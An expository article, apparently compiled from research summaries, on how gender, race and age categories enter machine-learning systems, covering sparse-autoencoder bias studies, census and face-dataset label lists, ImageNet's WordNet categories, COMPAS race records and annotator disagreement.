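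A probe finds only what its trainer asks for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to avoid this by splitting activations into separate features without any labels. An encoder converts the activations, x, into a list of feature strengths, z, and a decoder uses z to reconstruct x as closely as possible. One common version minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|)

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. The training program therefore looks for a set of features of which only a few are needed for any one text. Researchers choose m, the number of features, and λ, the weight of the second penalty. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a variant that simply keeps the k strongest features and sets the others to zero.

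This calculation doesn't refer to race or gender, so a feature that tracked either would be closer to a discovery than a probe's direction is. But the features are only numbered, so somebody has to find the relevant one and say what it means.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked for race among about 16,000 features in each of two Gemma models from Google. Using hospital discharge summaries from patients recorded as Black or White, they trained a probe to predict recorded race from the features. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race. In both models, the most predictive feature was one that existing descriptions linked to African Americans. On its own, it predicted recorded race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It responded to the words "African-American", but also to incarceration, gunshot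 wounds and cocaine.

Such a feature is hard to name. "Black patients" fits some of the text, and "what American writing associates with Black people" fits more of it. Ahsan and Wallace had already found that names for features depend on who is reading. A public catalogue described one feature as about vehicle maintenance, but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacement. Ahsan and Wallace had another language model write new descriptions from clinical examples.

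When Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the feature, the share of patients whom the models judged likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening the corresponding "white" features lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. The models' written explanations never mentioned race.

Other researchers have a model do the naming and give it written criteria. *Retrieval is Enough*, a 2026 paper on automated interpretability, includes an instruction to select "gender-relevant" features, defined by pronouns, names, titles and references to gender roles. The instruction excludes features with only weak or indirect associations, so a feature for some subtler pattern would not count as gender.

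A model's activations can also differ strongly by race without any feature for race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) compared 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. The models approved both groups equally often. But inside the main model, the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer almost to the end, and adding it back at a sensitive layer could reverse decisions. The researchers could not trace this difference to specific features with sparse autoencoders. They found it by sorting the applications by race and subtracting one group's average activations from the other's, so they had supplied the racial division beforehand.

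### What sixteen language models associate with gender

Researchers can also study which words a model predicts, without examining its activations. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) did this in *Gender Trouble in Language Models* with 16 openly available models: four versions each of GPT-2, T5 and Llama, and two each of RoBERTa and Mistral. The models ranged in size from 60.5 million to 70.6 billion parameters (adjustable values).

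Hafner and colleagues based their test on the philosopher Judith Butler's theory of gender performativity, which holds that people produce gender through what they repeatedly do and say. On this view, language helps create the link between gender and sex, and the available words limit which genders people can imagine. The researchers therefore tested the categories themselves, whereas most audits of gender bias take "woman" and "man" for granted and check whether a model links women with certain jobs. They required that a model not conflate gender with biological sex, that it represent all gender terms meaningfully, and that it not attach harmful stereotypes to any of them.

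For the first requirement, Hafner and colleagues used sentences such as "The person who has testosterone is" and measured the probability of seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", a term used by some Indigenous North Americans. The sentences covered five characteristics usually considered male, such as a prostate, and five usually considered female, such as a uterus. The researchers called a pairing "folk" if it matched a male characteristic with "a man" or a female one with "a woman", and "subversive" otherwise.

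Every model always gave its highest probability to either "a man" or "a woman". The largest Llama and Mistral models chose the folk ending for all ten characteristics, and the largest models of the other three families did so for most. A summary score, which is higher the more a model favours folk pairings, was positive for every model, ranging from 0.42 for the smallest T5 to 3.22 for Mixtral, the larger Mistral model.

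The published formula for this score adds the logarithms of the probabilities for the 10 folk pairings and subtracts those for the 60 others. Since these logarithms are negative, a model that gave all 70 pairings the same probability would still score above zero. The reported scores are much too small to be such sums, so Hafner and colleagues presumably compared averages. If they did, and used natural logarithms, a folk pairing was typically about 1.5 times as probable as one of the others in the smallest T5 and about 25 times as probable in Mixtral.

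Part of that gap may be due to "genderfluid" being a rarer word than "man". A second measure avoids this problem by comparing how probable the same ending is after two matched beginnings, such as one mentioning testosterone and one mentioning oestrogen. On this measure too, "a man" was generally more probable after the male characteristic and "a woman" after the female one, and the pattern was more consistent in larger models. The other five terms showed no consistent pattern.

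Larger models also had higher summary scores (rank correlation 0.89). The larger models are mostly newer and trained on different text, which could explain some of this. But the largest model in each family scored higher than the smallest, and the four GPT-2 models share their training data, as do the four T5 models. So size itself seems to matter, at least among these models, which all date from 2024 or earlier. Hafner and colleagues tested only English, so the result may not hold for languages that treat gender differently.

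To test the second requirement, the researchers compared the gender terms with 47 unrelated nouns, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". The largest T5 consistently gave all five terms other than "a man" and "a woman" a lower probability than the median noun. Mixtral did the same for "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". To test for stereotypes, the researchers measured the probability of 110 illnesses after unfinished sentences such as "The person who is nonbinary has". Compared with "a man", the transgender and gender-diverse terms consistently raised the probability of mental illnesses relative to physical ones. None of the 16 models met all three requirements.

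A model that expects a person with a prostate to be a man is right about most people, so not every positive score should count as an error. The scores measure how closely the models tie gender to sex, but the judgement that they should not do so comes from the theory. Researchers who try to correct models also make such judgements. Hafner and colleagues mention a well-known method from 2016 that removed the association between women and homemaking but deliberately kept the one between "she" and ovarian cancer.

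The objection is weaker against the comparison with windscreens, because no person is a windscreen. The low probability shows that the training text gave the model little basis for predicting that a person would be described as "genderfluid". It does not prove that the model has failed to learn that the word describes people, since rare words get low probabilities anyway.

The results on illness illustrate how a category's history enters a model through text. Psychiatric manuals classified gender variance as a disorder for decades, and doctors, journalists and critics wrote about it in those terms. Through such text, the diagnosis affects which words the models predict, without anyone having to supply it as a label.

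### Race and sex in medical images

Medical scans, unlike text, don't contain writers' descriptions of people, so they might seem to provide a cleaner test. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from several kinds of scan, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for x-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

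The researchers tried to find out what the models relied on. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. The models still worked when the researchers removed the brightest areas, such as bone, and usually worked with only a ninth of the picture. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that similar models are also very good at predicting gender and age.

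Gichoya and colleagues gave their models the race labels, and defined race as a social, political and legal construct. The models' high accuracy shows that something in the images correlates with the labels, but not that a model would have divided patients this way without them, or that the correlate is biological. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) points out that self-reported race is an imperfect proxy for ancestry and also reflects social conditions, environment and health care.

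Later work has made a partly technical explanation more likely. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the information lies in the shades of grey rather than the anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that a count of how many pixels have each shade is enough to predict race. They also cite evidence that how staff take the picture, such as the angle of view, contributes a great deal. *RadDiff* (2026) likewise attributes the models' success largely to non-biological factors. These findings differ from those of Gichoya and colleagues, who had looked for such factors and found none that could explain the result.

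Sutariya and Petersen's own experiment tests more directly whether a network learns race categories without being given them. They trained a network to recognise diseases in chest x-rays, froze it, and only then trained a race classifier on its internal features. The classifier's AUC was 0.64 on the same collection of x-rays and 0.62 on another, which is better than chance but far below what Gichoya and colleagues achieved by training on race labels. In earlier work that Sutariya and Petersen describe, networks trained to detect disease represented race about as strongly as one trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, so learning to detect disease had apparently done little to make the networks group patients by race.

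The label sets also differ between studies. Sutariya and Petersen used four groups: White, Black, Asian and Hispanic. For CheXpert, one of the same two collections, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) used labels that distribute Hispanic patients among the race groups, and excluded everyone recorded as "Other" or "Unknown". A classifier can learn some correlate of either list, so we can't use the x-rays to determine which is right.

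Sex is probably the best candidate for a category that models discover on their own, because a chest x-ray shows breast tissue and the size of the ribcage. Some newer medical models learn from images alone, without diagnoses or demographic labels. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) examines such models and adds that a model may encode a trait without using it to predict disease. When a model does use the trait, it may be because the trait and the disease share a biological cause. Even a model that separated male from female bodies perfectly would not have learned how a hospital records the sex of a transgender patient.

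### Do different models arrive at the same categories?

A single model's patterns may be accidents of its training, but this is less likely if many different models arrive at the same ones. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, predicts that they will. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the hypothesis as the claim that, as models grow and improve, their internal representations converge towards one that reflects the true statistical structure of the world, whatever the models' design or type of data. A realist about social categories could hope to find "woman" and "man" in that common representation.

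Researchers test the hypothesis by giving two models the same items and comparing how each arranges them. A local measure might list the ten items nearest to "nurse" in each model and count how many appear on both lists. A global measure compares the whole arrangement, including items far apart. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

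*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenged how researchers had measured the trend. Larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. For example, if the reported score is the best match between any two layers, models with more layers have more chances of a high score by luck. The remedy is to shuffle the items, so that "nurse" in one model is paired with, say, "bridge" in the other, and measure the score that arises by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction largely removed the global trend. Larger models were still more similar in which items are close neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are.

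*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction for choosing the best layers can make the global trend disappear, and concludes that global convergence remains an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding*, a 2026 comparison of language models, found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 on a global measure of similarity compared with 0.612. Some of the similarity must therefore come from the models' shared design. Training may still add common structure, because untrained models may be alike for different reasons than trained ones.

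Even if two models agreed on which words are neighbours, that would not be enough to supply a category. Both might place "nurse" next to "midwife" but differ on how far either word is from "man", and clusters depend on such distances.

### The world or the writers?

Even if models converged completely, it could be because they had found the structure of the world or because they had learned from people with the same habits of description. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) criticises inferring a single underlying reality from shared statistical structure, and the evidence on gender and race gives good reason to be careful about that inference.

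Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could examine the training text of OLMo, one of the models they studied. The gender that OLMo associated with an occupation had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of women among people with that occupation in the text. For sports, the correlation was 0.78. The larger models' associations also followed employment statistics. The text probably matches those statistics for many occupations, and for these we would expect the same associations whether the models reflected the text or actual employment.

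Models can learn writers' distortions as well as real differences between groups. Ahsan and Wallace asked a Gemma model to invent patients with a history of cocaine abuse, and 88% of the patients were Black. This greatly exaggerates any real difference, so a real difference alone cannot explain it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found American stereotypes in the French and Chinese models, and suggested that the models had learned them from shared English-language sources. If so, the models' agreement is weaker evidence about the world than agreement between independent sources would be.

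*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of four models, provides similar evidence. Concepts that often occur together in text clustered robustly in three of the models, but true synonyms did so in only one. This is more consistent with the models having learned which words people use together than with their all having arrived at the same meanings.

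Agreement between language models and models trained only on images is harder to explain by shared text. Such agreement would support the realist, though people also choose what to photograph, and models such as CLIP learn from captions people wrote as well as from pictures. A more direct test would compare models trained on text from societies that classify people differently. If these models still formed the same groups, the writers' habits would be a less plausible explanation.

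For now, the people who wrote the training text seem to be among the main suppliers of the gender and race categories in language models. Most of them, like the compilers of WordNet, are not designers. But developers also influence the categories when they select the text. *Queer NLP* (Weber, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that curated datasets underrepresent text about queer people, and that some developers filter it out because they fear it will be offensive. This filtering makes a model less likely to learn some gender categories, even though the developer has not written a list of genders.

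## Where do the lists of genders, ages and races come from?

Language models learn categories from many writers, but programs that label faces usually choose from a short list that someone fixed before training. A designer can copy the list from an existing source, use one that the law requires, or write a new one. Many lists combine these methods. For example, a law may require a government agency to use certain racial categories, and researchers who aren't bound by that law may copy them, then add or remove groups to suit their photographs.

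### Race in the US census

Many lists of races in machine learning derive from the US census, whose categories have changed often. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) traces these changes. The first census, in 1790, divided the population into free white males aged 16 and over, free white males under 16, free white females, all other free persons, and slaves. The list covered race, sex, age and legal status, but it recorded sex only for white people and age only for white males.

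If census takers applied their categories consistently, the US census would have changed its racial classification of a woman who lived from 1865 to 1935, and had one Black grandparent and three white ones, four times. She would have been "mulatto" in 1870 and 1880, when the word covered anyone who was Black and of at least one other race, and "quadroon" in 1890, when the census added that category for people with "one-fourth black blood". The 1900 census dropped the mixed categories, so she would have been "Negro". She would have been "mulatto" again in 1910 and 1920, and "Negro" in 1930, when the census adopted the one-drop rule, under which any African ancestry made a person Black.

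The courts were no more consistent. A 1790 law limited naturalisation to "free white persons". In 1922 the Supreme Court denied citizenship to Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, because he was "clearly of a race which is not Caucasian". A year later it denied citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in Punjab, ruling that he was Caucasian but not white. Congress removed the racial restriction on Asian immigrants only in 1952.

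Today's federal race and ethnicity categories come from Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) last revised in March 2024. The law firm Ogletree Deakins calls this the first major revision since 1997. *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) requires forms to ask about race and ethnicity in one question, instead of asking about Hispanic origin separately, and people may give more than one answer. It also separates "Middle Eastern or North African" from "White". The other five minimum categories are American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black or African American, Hispanic or Latino, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander.

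Agencies have until September 28, 2029 to update their forms, six months after the original deadline. In March 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (2026) also gave them another year, until March 28, 2027, to submit their plans. Federal data will therefore mix old and new lists for some time.

According to the Data Foundation's *Fact Sheet*, a federal agency does not have to collect data on race, but if it does, it must follow the directive that sets this list. University researchers who collect photographs of faces do not have to use the list. The office's page *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* describes the categories as "socio-political constructs" and says they do not define race biologically or genetically.

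### FairFace's seven races and UTKFace's five

FairFace is a collection of 108,501 photographs of faces, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built it because white faces heavily outnumbered others in earlier collections, so they needed a list of races to balance. They were unusually open about how they made that list.

FairFace starts from what it calls a commonly accepted race classification from the US Census Bureau: White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American, and Latino. It notes that Latino is often treated as an ethnicity but counts it as a race, "which can be judged from the facial appearance". It then splits off Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian because "they look clearly distinct", and drops Hawaiian and Pacific Islander and Native American, for which it found very few examples. The final categories are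 White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino.

So the list was partly copied and partly designed, and it also depended on which photographs were available. Kärkkäinen and Joo began with a random sample of faces, then adjusted how many they took from each country, and stopped taking any from the United States and Europe once they had enough white faces. Most Native Americans and Native Hawaiians live in the United States, so this may have made them even harder to find. A classifier trained on FairFace will give a Native American one of the other seven labels simply because Flickr had few pictures of Native Americans.

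FairFace listed Latino alongside the other groups and separated Middle Eastern from White, which were the two main changes the federal government made five years later. But on a federal form, a Peruvian American with Japanese grandparents can tick both "Asian" and "Hispanic or Latino", whereas in FairFace, strangers look at a photograph and choose a single race for that person.

Kärkkäinen and Joo also considered using skin colour instead of race, as some other teams had done. They rejected it because it is heavily affected by lighting, varies widely within each group, and is only one dimension of race. Their measurements showed that skin colour doesn't help distinguish East Asian faces from white ones. This is a good argument that skin colour cannot stand in for their seven groups, but it doesn't show that the groups are visually distinct, which they had assumed when they drew up the list.

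UTKFace, an older collection of over 20,000 faces, has five groups: White, Black, Asian, Indian and "Others". The first three resemble the census list. Separating Indian from Asian was probably a judgement about appearance, like the one in FairFace, since current federal practice counts Indians as Asian. "Others" includes Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people, so a program trained on UTKFace learns to give a Mexican and an Iranian the same label.

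In *Excavating AI* (2019), the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen compare UTKFace's list of races to apartheid South Africa's four categories. They point out that South African officials used shifting criteria of appearance and reputation, and reclassified many people, some more than once. Both systems assume that an observer can assign a person to one of a few races. The comparison is weaker on consequences, because the South African list determined where people could live, whereas the effects of UTKFace's list depend on what its users build.

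### How face databases justify their genders

The lists of genders are shorter, and their makers have explained them even less. The most thorough evidence comes from Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*. They gathered 277 papers on facial recognition and classification published from 2014 to 2019, identified the databases mentioned in them, and read the documentation for all 92 databases of images of people.

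Of the 92 databases, 34 had no information about race or gender, and 25 gave only overall figures, such as the percentage of women. The other 33 had a label for every image. Scheuerman and colleagues checked whether the makers of these 33 had cited a source for their categories or claimed expertise of their own, and whether they had described how they assigned the labels.

| | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
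| Databases that label every image | 33 | 15 |
| Makers gave a source for the categories | 2 | 3 |
| Makers described how they assigned the labels | 4 | 6 |

All but one of the gender lists had two categories, such as "male" and "female". The exception was RAF-DB, a database of facial expressions, whose makers recorded 5% of faces as "unsure". PubFig, a collection of celebrity photos, had the labels "male" and "attractive woman" but no label for other women.

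The racial lists, in contrast, varied widely. The Radboud Faces Database had only "Caucasian" and "Moroccan", which makes more sense given that Radboud is a Dutch university and Moroccans are among the largest minorities in the Netherlands. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M team wrote of "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid" people, and believed these were all the major races in the world.

The two databases with a source for their genders were IBM's Diversity in Faces and the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of politicians' portraits for testing commercial gender classifiers. The benchmark's makers said they used "male" and "female" because the classifiers and existing benchmarks did. This is sensible, since a classifier can't be scored fairly on an answer it is unable to give. But it also helps explain why the list persists, because researchers who test a two-gender classifier label their own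 photographs with the same two genders. The makers of both databases acknowledged that two categories were a limitation.

Even a team that wanted a longer list of genders relied on precedent. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a study of the people in ImageNet, says it is debatable whether anyone can categorise gender at all, but follows earlier work in using "Male", "Female" and "Unsure". The team meant "Unsure" to cover both unclear pictures and people with diverse gender expression, so the label doesn't distinguish a lack of evidence from a way of presenting oneself.

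Scheuerman and colleagues studied documentation, so some of the 31 teams that gave no reason for their choice of genders may have had one they never wrote down. Their sample also came from academic papers, which reveal little about companies' private collections. Still, an engineer who downloads a database usually has only the documentation to go on.

### Where the age groups begin and end

FairFace divides ages into nine ranges: 0–2, 3–9, the six decades from 10–19 to 60–69, and 70 or over. Yang and colleagues used four groups taken from discrimination law: under 18, 18 to 40, 40 to 65, and over 65. They put a border at 40 because American law protects workers from age discrimination from that age.

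Ages grouped by one list generally cannot be regrouped by the other. Suppose the shop wants to know how many of its visitors are under 18. FairFace's third range runs from 10 to 19, so no combination of its ranges ends at 18. None ends at 65 either, and the only border the two lists share is at 40. A dataset on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, reuses FairFace's labels in sentences, one of which describes a person as approximately 10 to 19 years old. UTKFace is more flexible because it gives each face an estimated age in years, from 0 to 116, which users can group however they like.

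Yang and colleagues chose legal age groups, though no law required them to, because they wanted to find out whether ImageNet underrepresented people whom the law protects. Legal age boundaries are more useful for this than grouping people by decade.

They also took from the law a list of traits to consider: race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, gender, sexual orientation, disability, age, military history and family status. They judged that only colour, gender and age could be seen in a picture, and used skin colour, in three shades, as a substitute for race. Kärkkäinen and Joo, working in the same year, had concluded that race was visible and that skin colour was an inadequate substitute. Both teams were trying to make datasets fairer and limited themselves to traits they thought a photograph could show, but they disagreed about whether race was one of them.

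### The dictionary behind ImageNet

The categories in ImageNet come from WordNet, a database of English words that researchers at Princeton began in the 1980s. WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms and arranges the nouns in a hierarchy, so that a coffee table is a kind of table. For each set of nouns, the ImageNet team collected pictures from search engines and paid online workers to confirm that the pictures showed what the nouns described.

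A dictionary such as WordNet is right to include "loser" as a noun for a kind of person, because people use the word that way. In a label set, however, the same word becomes one of the answers that a program can give about somebody's photograph. The ImageNet team foresaw part of this problem, and in 2009 they removed every set of synonyms whose WordNet definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur". But this filter relied on WordNet's own warnings, and many offensive categories had none.

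Crawford and Paglen described the labels that were left. A child in sunglasses was labelled a "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", and a woman asleep on a plane was labelled a "snob". WordNet's hierarchy also contained assumptions. Under "adult body" it had only a male and a female body, and it placed "hermaphrodite" below "bisexual", which was itself a kind of "sensualist". It had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, although a person's face doesn't show their academic rank.

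To let the public see this, Crawford and Paglen trained a classifier only on the categories of people and put it online in 2019 as *ImageNet Roulette*. A visitor uploaded a photograph, the program looked for a face, and the classifier returned the best-fitting label. According to Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019), some people got "woman" or "person", some got labels as specific as "microeconomist", and many got racist labels.

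This showed what the dataset contained, but not how ordinary products used it. Most engineers used ImageNet to recognise objects, and the version for its annual competition had only three categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Crawford and Paglen acknowledged that they had deliberately chosen the worst part of the data. Their larger claim was that deleting bad words cannot repair such a dataset, because sorting pictures of people into categories is always a political act. The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that they still welcomed the ImageNet team's announcement that it would remove about 600,000 images, and called it a first step.

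The team had started to withdraw pictures of people in January 2019, eight months before the essay appeared. Yang and colleagues, who included two of ImageNet's creators, reviewed all 2,832 categories of people in two stages. In the first, 12 graduate students from their department flagged any category that was offensive in itself or "sensitive", meaning that it could offend if misapplied, such as "orphan" or "Zen Buddhist". They flagged 1,593 categories containing 600,040 images, just over half of all the pictures of people.

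In the second stage, online workers rated how easily they could form a mental image of each of the 1,239 remaining categories, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The team proposed keeping only those with an average of at least 4, which left the 158 categories. "Skier" passed with 4.5, while "hobbyist" failed with 1.2.

The rating measures how easily people can picture a category, which is slightly different from whether a classifier can recognise it in a photograph. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, probably because people with a daughter can easily picture her, and "sister" scored 4.6, although neither relationship is visible in a photograph of a woman. Yang and colleagues recognised the problem but used the rating because psychologists had a well-tested procedure for it.

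They also tested whether categories that people find hard to picture are hard for a computer to recognise. A network trained on 143 of the categories correctly classified 63.8% of test images in categories that had passed and 53.0% in those that had failed. The category "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, helps to explain why the difference is smaller than one might expect. It had a rating of only 2.5, but the network recognised it 89% of the time. Search engines had returned pictures of ancient objects, workers had approved them, and the network had learned to recognise the objects.

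The same thing can happen with nationality. Nobody can reliably tell from a photograph that someone is Bahamian, but a search for the word brings up people in traditional Bahamian costume, because search engines rank distinctive pictures highly. A classifier trained on these pictures could score well on "Bahamian" by recognising the costume. So high accuracy, even on new images, is not enough to show that a category of people is visible.

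Cleaning up ImageNet did not remove the unsafe categories from copies of it. Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of the 1,593 unsafe categories in Tencent ML-Images. The ImageNet team released its revised version in 2021, but *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) examined 65 models from a popular library and found that only one had been trained on it. Another 24 used the official version from 2011, and most of the rest used companies' own versions. Engineers who build on such a model generally replace its list of categories with a new one, so few of these models will ever label anyone a "loser", but the old categories still influenced which visual features the models learned to detect.

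Luccioni and Crawford also found problems in the 158 categories that remained. "Friend" and "stranger" describe a relation to someone outside the picture, and every image in the "rapper" category showed a Black man. The team had removed the categories most likely to insult people, but this did not catch "rapper", because the word is harmless and the stereotype was in the choice of pictures.

### A sheriff's records become ground truth

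Researchers take some lists from existing records. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as high risk more often than white people. COMPAS did not use race as an input, so ProPublica took each defendant's race from the classifications of the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. These were black, white, Hispanic, Asian and Native American, with 343 cases marked "Other".

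In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) report that ProPublica built the COMPAS dataset by matching the court's criminal records with the sheriff's jail records and COMPAS scores, using names and dates of birth. They note that the dataset's list of races has no category for Pacific Islanders and treats Hispanic as a race, unlike federal forms of the time. A defendant who was both Black and Hispanic would have had to be recorded as one or the other.

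Researchers working on group fairness soon found a second use for the data. Group fairness requires a measure such as the error rate to be equal across specified groups, so they needed real cases in which somebody had recorded people's race. Fabris and colleagues surveyed 558 articles on fairness and found that 81 used the COMPAS data. Researchers who compared error rates by race in this data treated the sheriff's entries as the truth about who was Black and who was white.

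Benthall and Haynes objected that critics had examined the algorithm closely but largely ignored how the sheriff's office produced its racial statistics. An officer might judge a defendant's race by sight, ask the defendant, or copy an earlier record, and these methods might give different answers. A few wrong entries would be unlikely to create a large gap between Black and white defendants, so the objection does not refute the audit. The race that officials perceive may even be the right thing to measure when studying how they treat people. But the researchers have then measured the sheriff's perception, and someone who wants to know how defendants identify themselves needs other data.

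The only dataset more popular in the survey, with 118 articles, was Adult, which comes from data the US government collected in 1994. Respondents reported their own race, so the labels don't depend on an officer's guess, but they had to choose from the categories of the day, which included "Asian Pacific Islander". Adult still uses that category, although the federal standard has since divided it in two.

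## How do annotators turn a list of categories into labels?

A list of races has no rules for sorting people into them, so annotators have to choose a label for each photograph, and two teams with the same list may choose differently. If they do, their datasets contain two different categories called "White", and classifiers trained on them will label some faces differently.

### Four datasets with the same four races

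In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) measured this disagreement in four face datasets that researchers use to study fairness: FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW. All four have the categories Black, White, South Asian and Asian, under slightly different names. FairFace's list is longer, so they merged its East Asian and Southeast Asian faces and used only the four shared categories.

The researchers could not send new faces to the original annotators, so they trained a classifier on each collection as a stand-in. A classifier that reproduces a collection's labels has learned something close to the rules behind them and can apply those rules to any face. The researchers cropped and aligned all the faces identically and trained the same kind of network on 80% of each collection. They then tested each classifier on the remaining 20% and on the other three collections.

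| Trained on | Faces | People | Accuracy on the same collection | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 20,000 | 800 | 0.903 | 0.722 |
| RFW | 40,573 | 11,400 | 0.930 | 0.808 |
| FairFace | 71,781 | 71,781 | 0.857 | 0.810 |
| LAOFIW | 9,906 | 9,906 | 0.809 | 0.765 |

Guessing among four equally common categories would give an accuracy of about 0.25, so even 0.722 shows that the collections have a lot in common. Khan and Fu inferred that all four share a core set of rules. The large drop for BFW probably exaggerates the disagreement. BFW has about 25 photographs of each person, so its classifier may have scored well on the test photographs partly by recognising people it had seen in training. FairFace and LAOFIW have one photograph of nearly every person, and their classifiers' accuracy fell by only about 0.045.

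To compare the classifiers without treating anyone's labels as correct, the researchers used Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Suppose three of the four classifiers label a face "White" and the other labels it "South Asian". Four classifiers form six pairs, and three of those pairs agree, so the agreement on this face is 0.5. The average over all faces is P, the agreement expected by chance is Pₑ, and

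κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

If every face split the classifiers three to one and chance agreement were 0.25, kappa would be 0.25/0.75, or 0.33.

Classifiers might disagree because the annotators had conflicting rules, or because some faces were unlike any in a classifier's training data. Khan and Fu tried to separate these explanations by dividing each collection into three parts, training a classifier on each part and measuring how well the three agreed about faces from other collections. If unfamiliar faces were the main problem, these classifiers should have agreed less than the original four, since each was trained on only a third of a collection. On average they agreed slightly more, with a kappa of 0.716 against 0.673 on BFW's faces and 0.596 against 0.549 on FairFace's. Khan and Fu concluded that the annotators' rules conflict.

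Three things make the test less decisive. The three parts of BFW probably lack the same kinds of faces, so classifiers trained on them may give an unfamiliar face the same label. LAOFIW was an exception, because the classifiers trained on its parts agreed less than the original four did. Annotators can also use clothes and surroundings, which were cropped out of the images given to the classifiers.

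Agreement also varied by race, with an average kappa of 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for White. Where a collection had many pictures of each person, the classifiers agreed about some people in nearly every picture and repeatedly disagreed about others, so poor photographs do not explain the disagreements.

To find out who those people might be, Khan and Fu collected pictures of eight ethnic groups, two from the region associated with each race. They chose groups that live far apart.

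| Race associated with the region | Group with higher agreement | Group with lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | Korean: 0.96 (34 faces) | Filipino: 0.47 (32 faces) |
| White | Icelandic: 0.94 (27 faces) | Sardinian: 0.49 (36 faces) |
| Black | Gambian: 0.89 (46 faces) | Ethiopian: 0.58 (49 faces) |
| South Asian | Bengali: 0.70 (47 faces) | Balochi: 0.35 (27 faces) |

The exact values are rough because each group has only 27 to 49 faces, gathered by hand from sources such as festival photographs and lists of public figures. They don't support any conclusion about the difference between Sardinians and Filipinos. But within each race, the classifiers agree much more on one group than on the other, and the gap is over 0.3 for all four races.

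Khan and Fu interpret this as evidence of stereotypes. On their account, the high agreement about Black faces does not mean that Black people are easier to identify. The collections may mostly picture people with West or Central African ancestry, like most African Americans, and so include few who look Ethiopian. If so, a dataset with equal numbers of Black, White, Asian and South Asian faces could still have almost no Ethiopians, and a group-fairness test on it would not detect a high error rate for them.

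### Reporting a fact and judging a case

The question that annotators answer also affects the labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four sets of rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each set prohibited anything with at least one of three features. The pet policy, for example, excluded dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

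The researchers gathered 2,000 images or comments for each code and had 20 annotators judge every item in each condition. In the first condition, the annotators did not see the rule and reported only whether each feature was present. The researchers then applied the rule themselves, counting a violation whenever an annotator had reported at least one feature. In the second condition, other annotators read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their decision.

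The factual questions yielded more violations than the other method under all four codes, though one would expect the two to yield the same number. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. The two methods differed significantly for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. Among meals where at least 20% of the factual answers disagreed with the majority, the figure was 63%.

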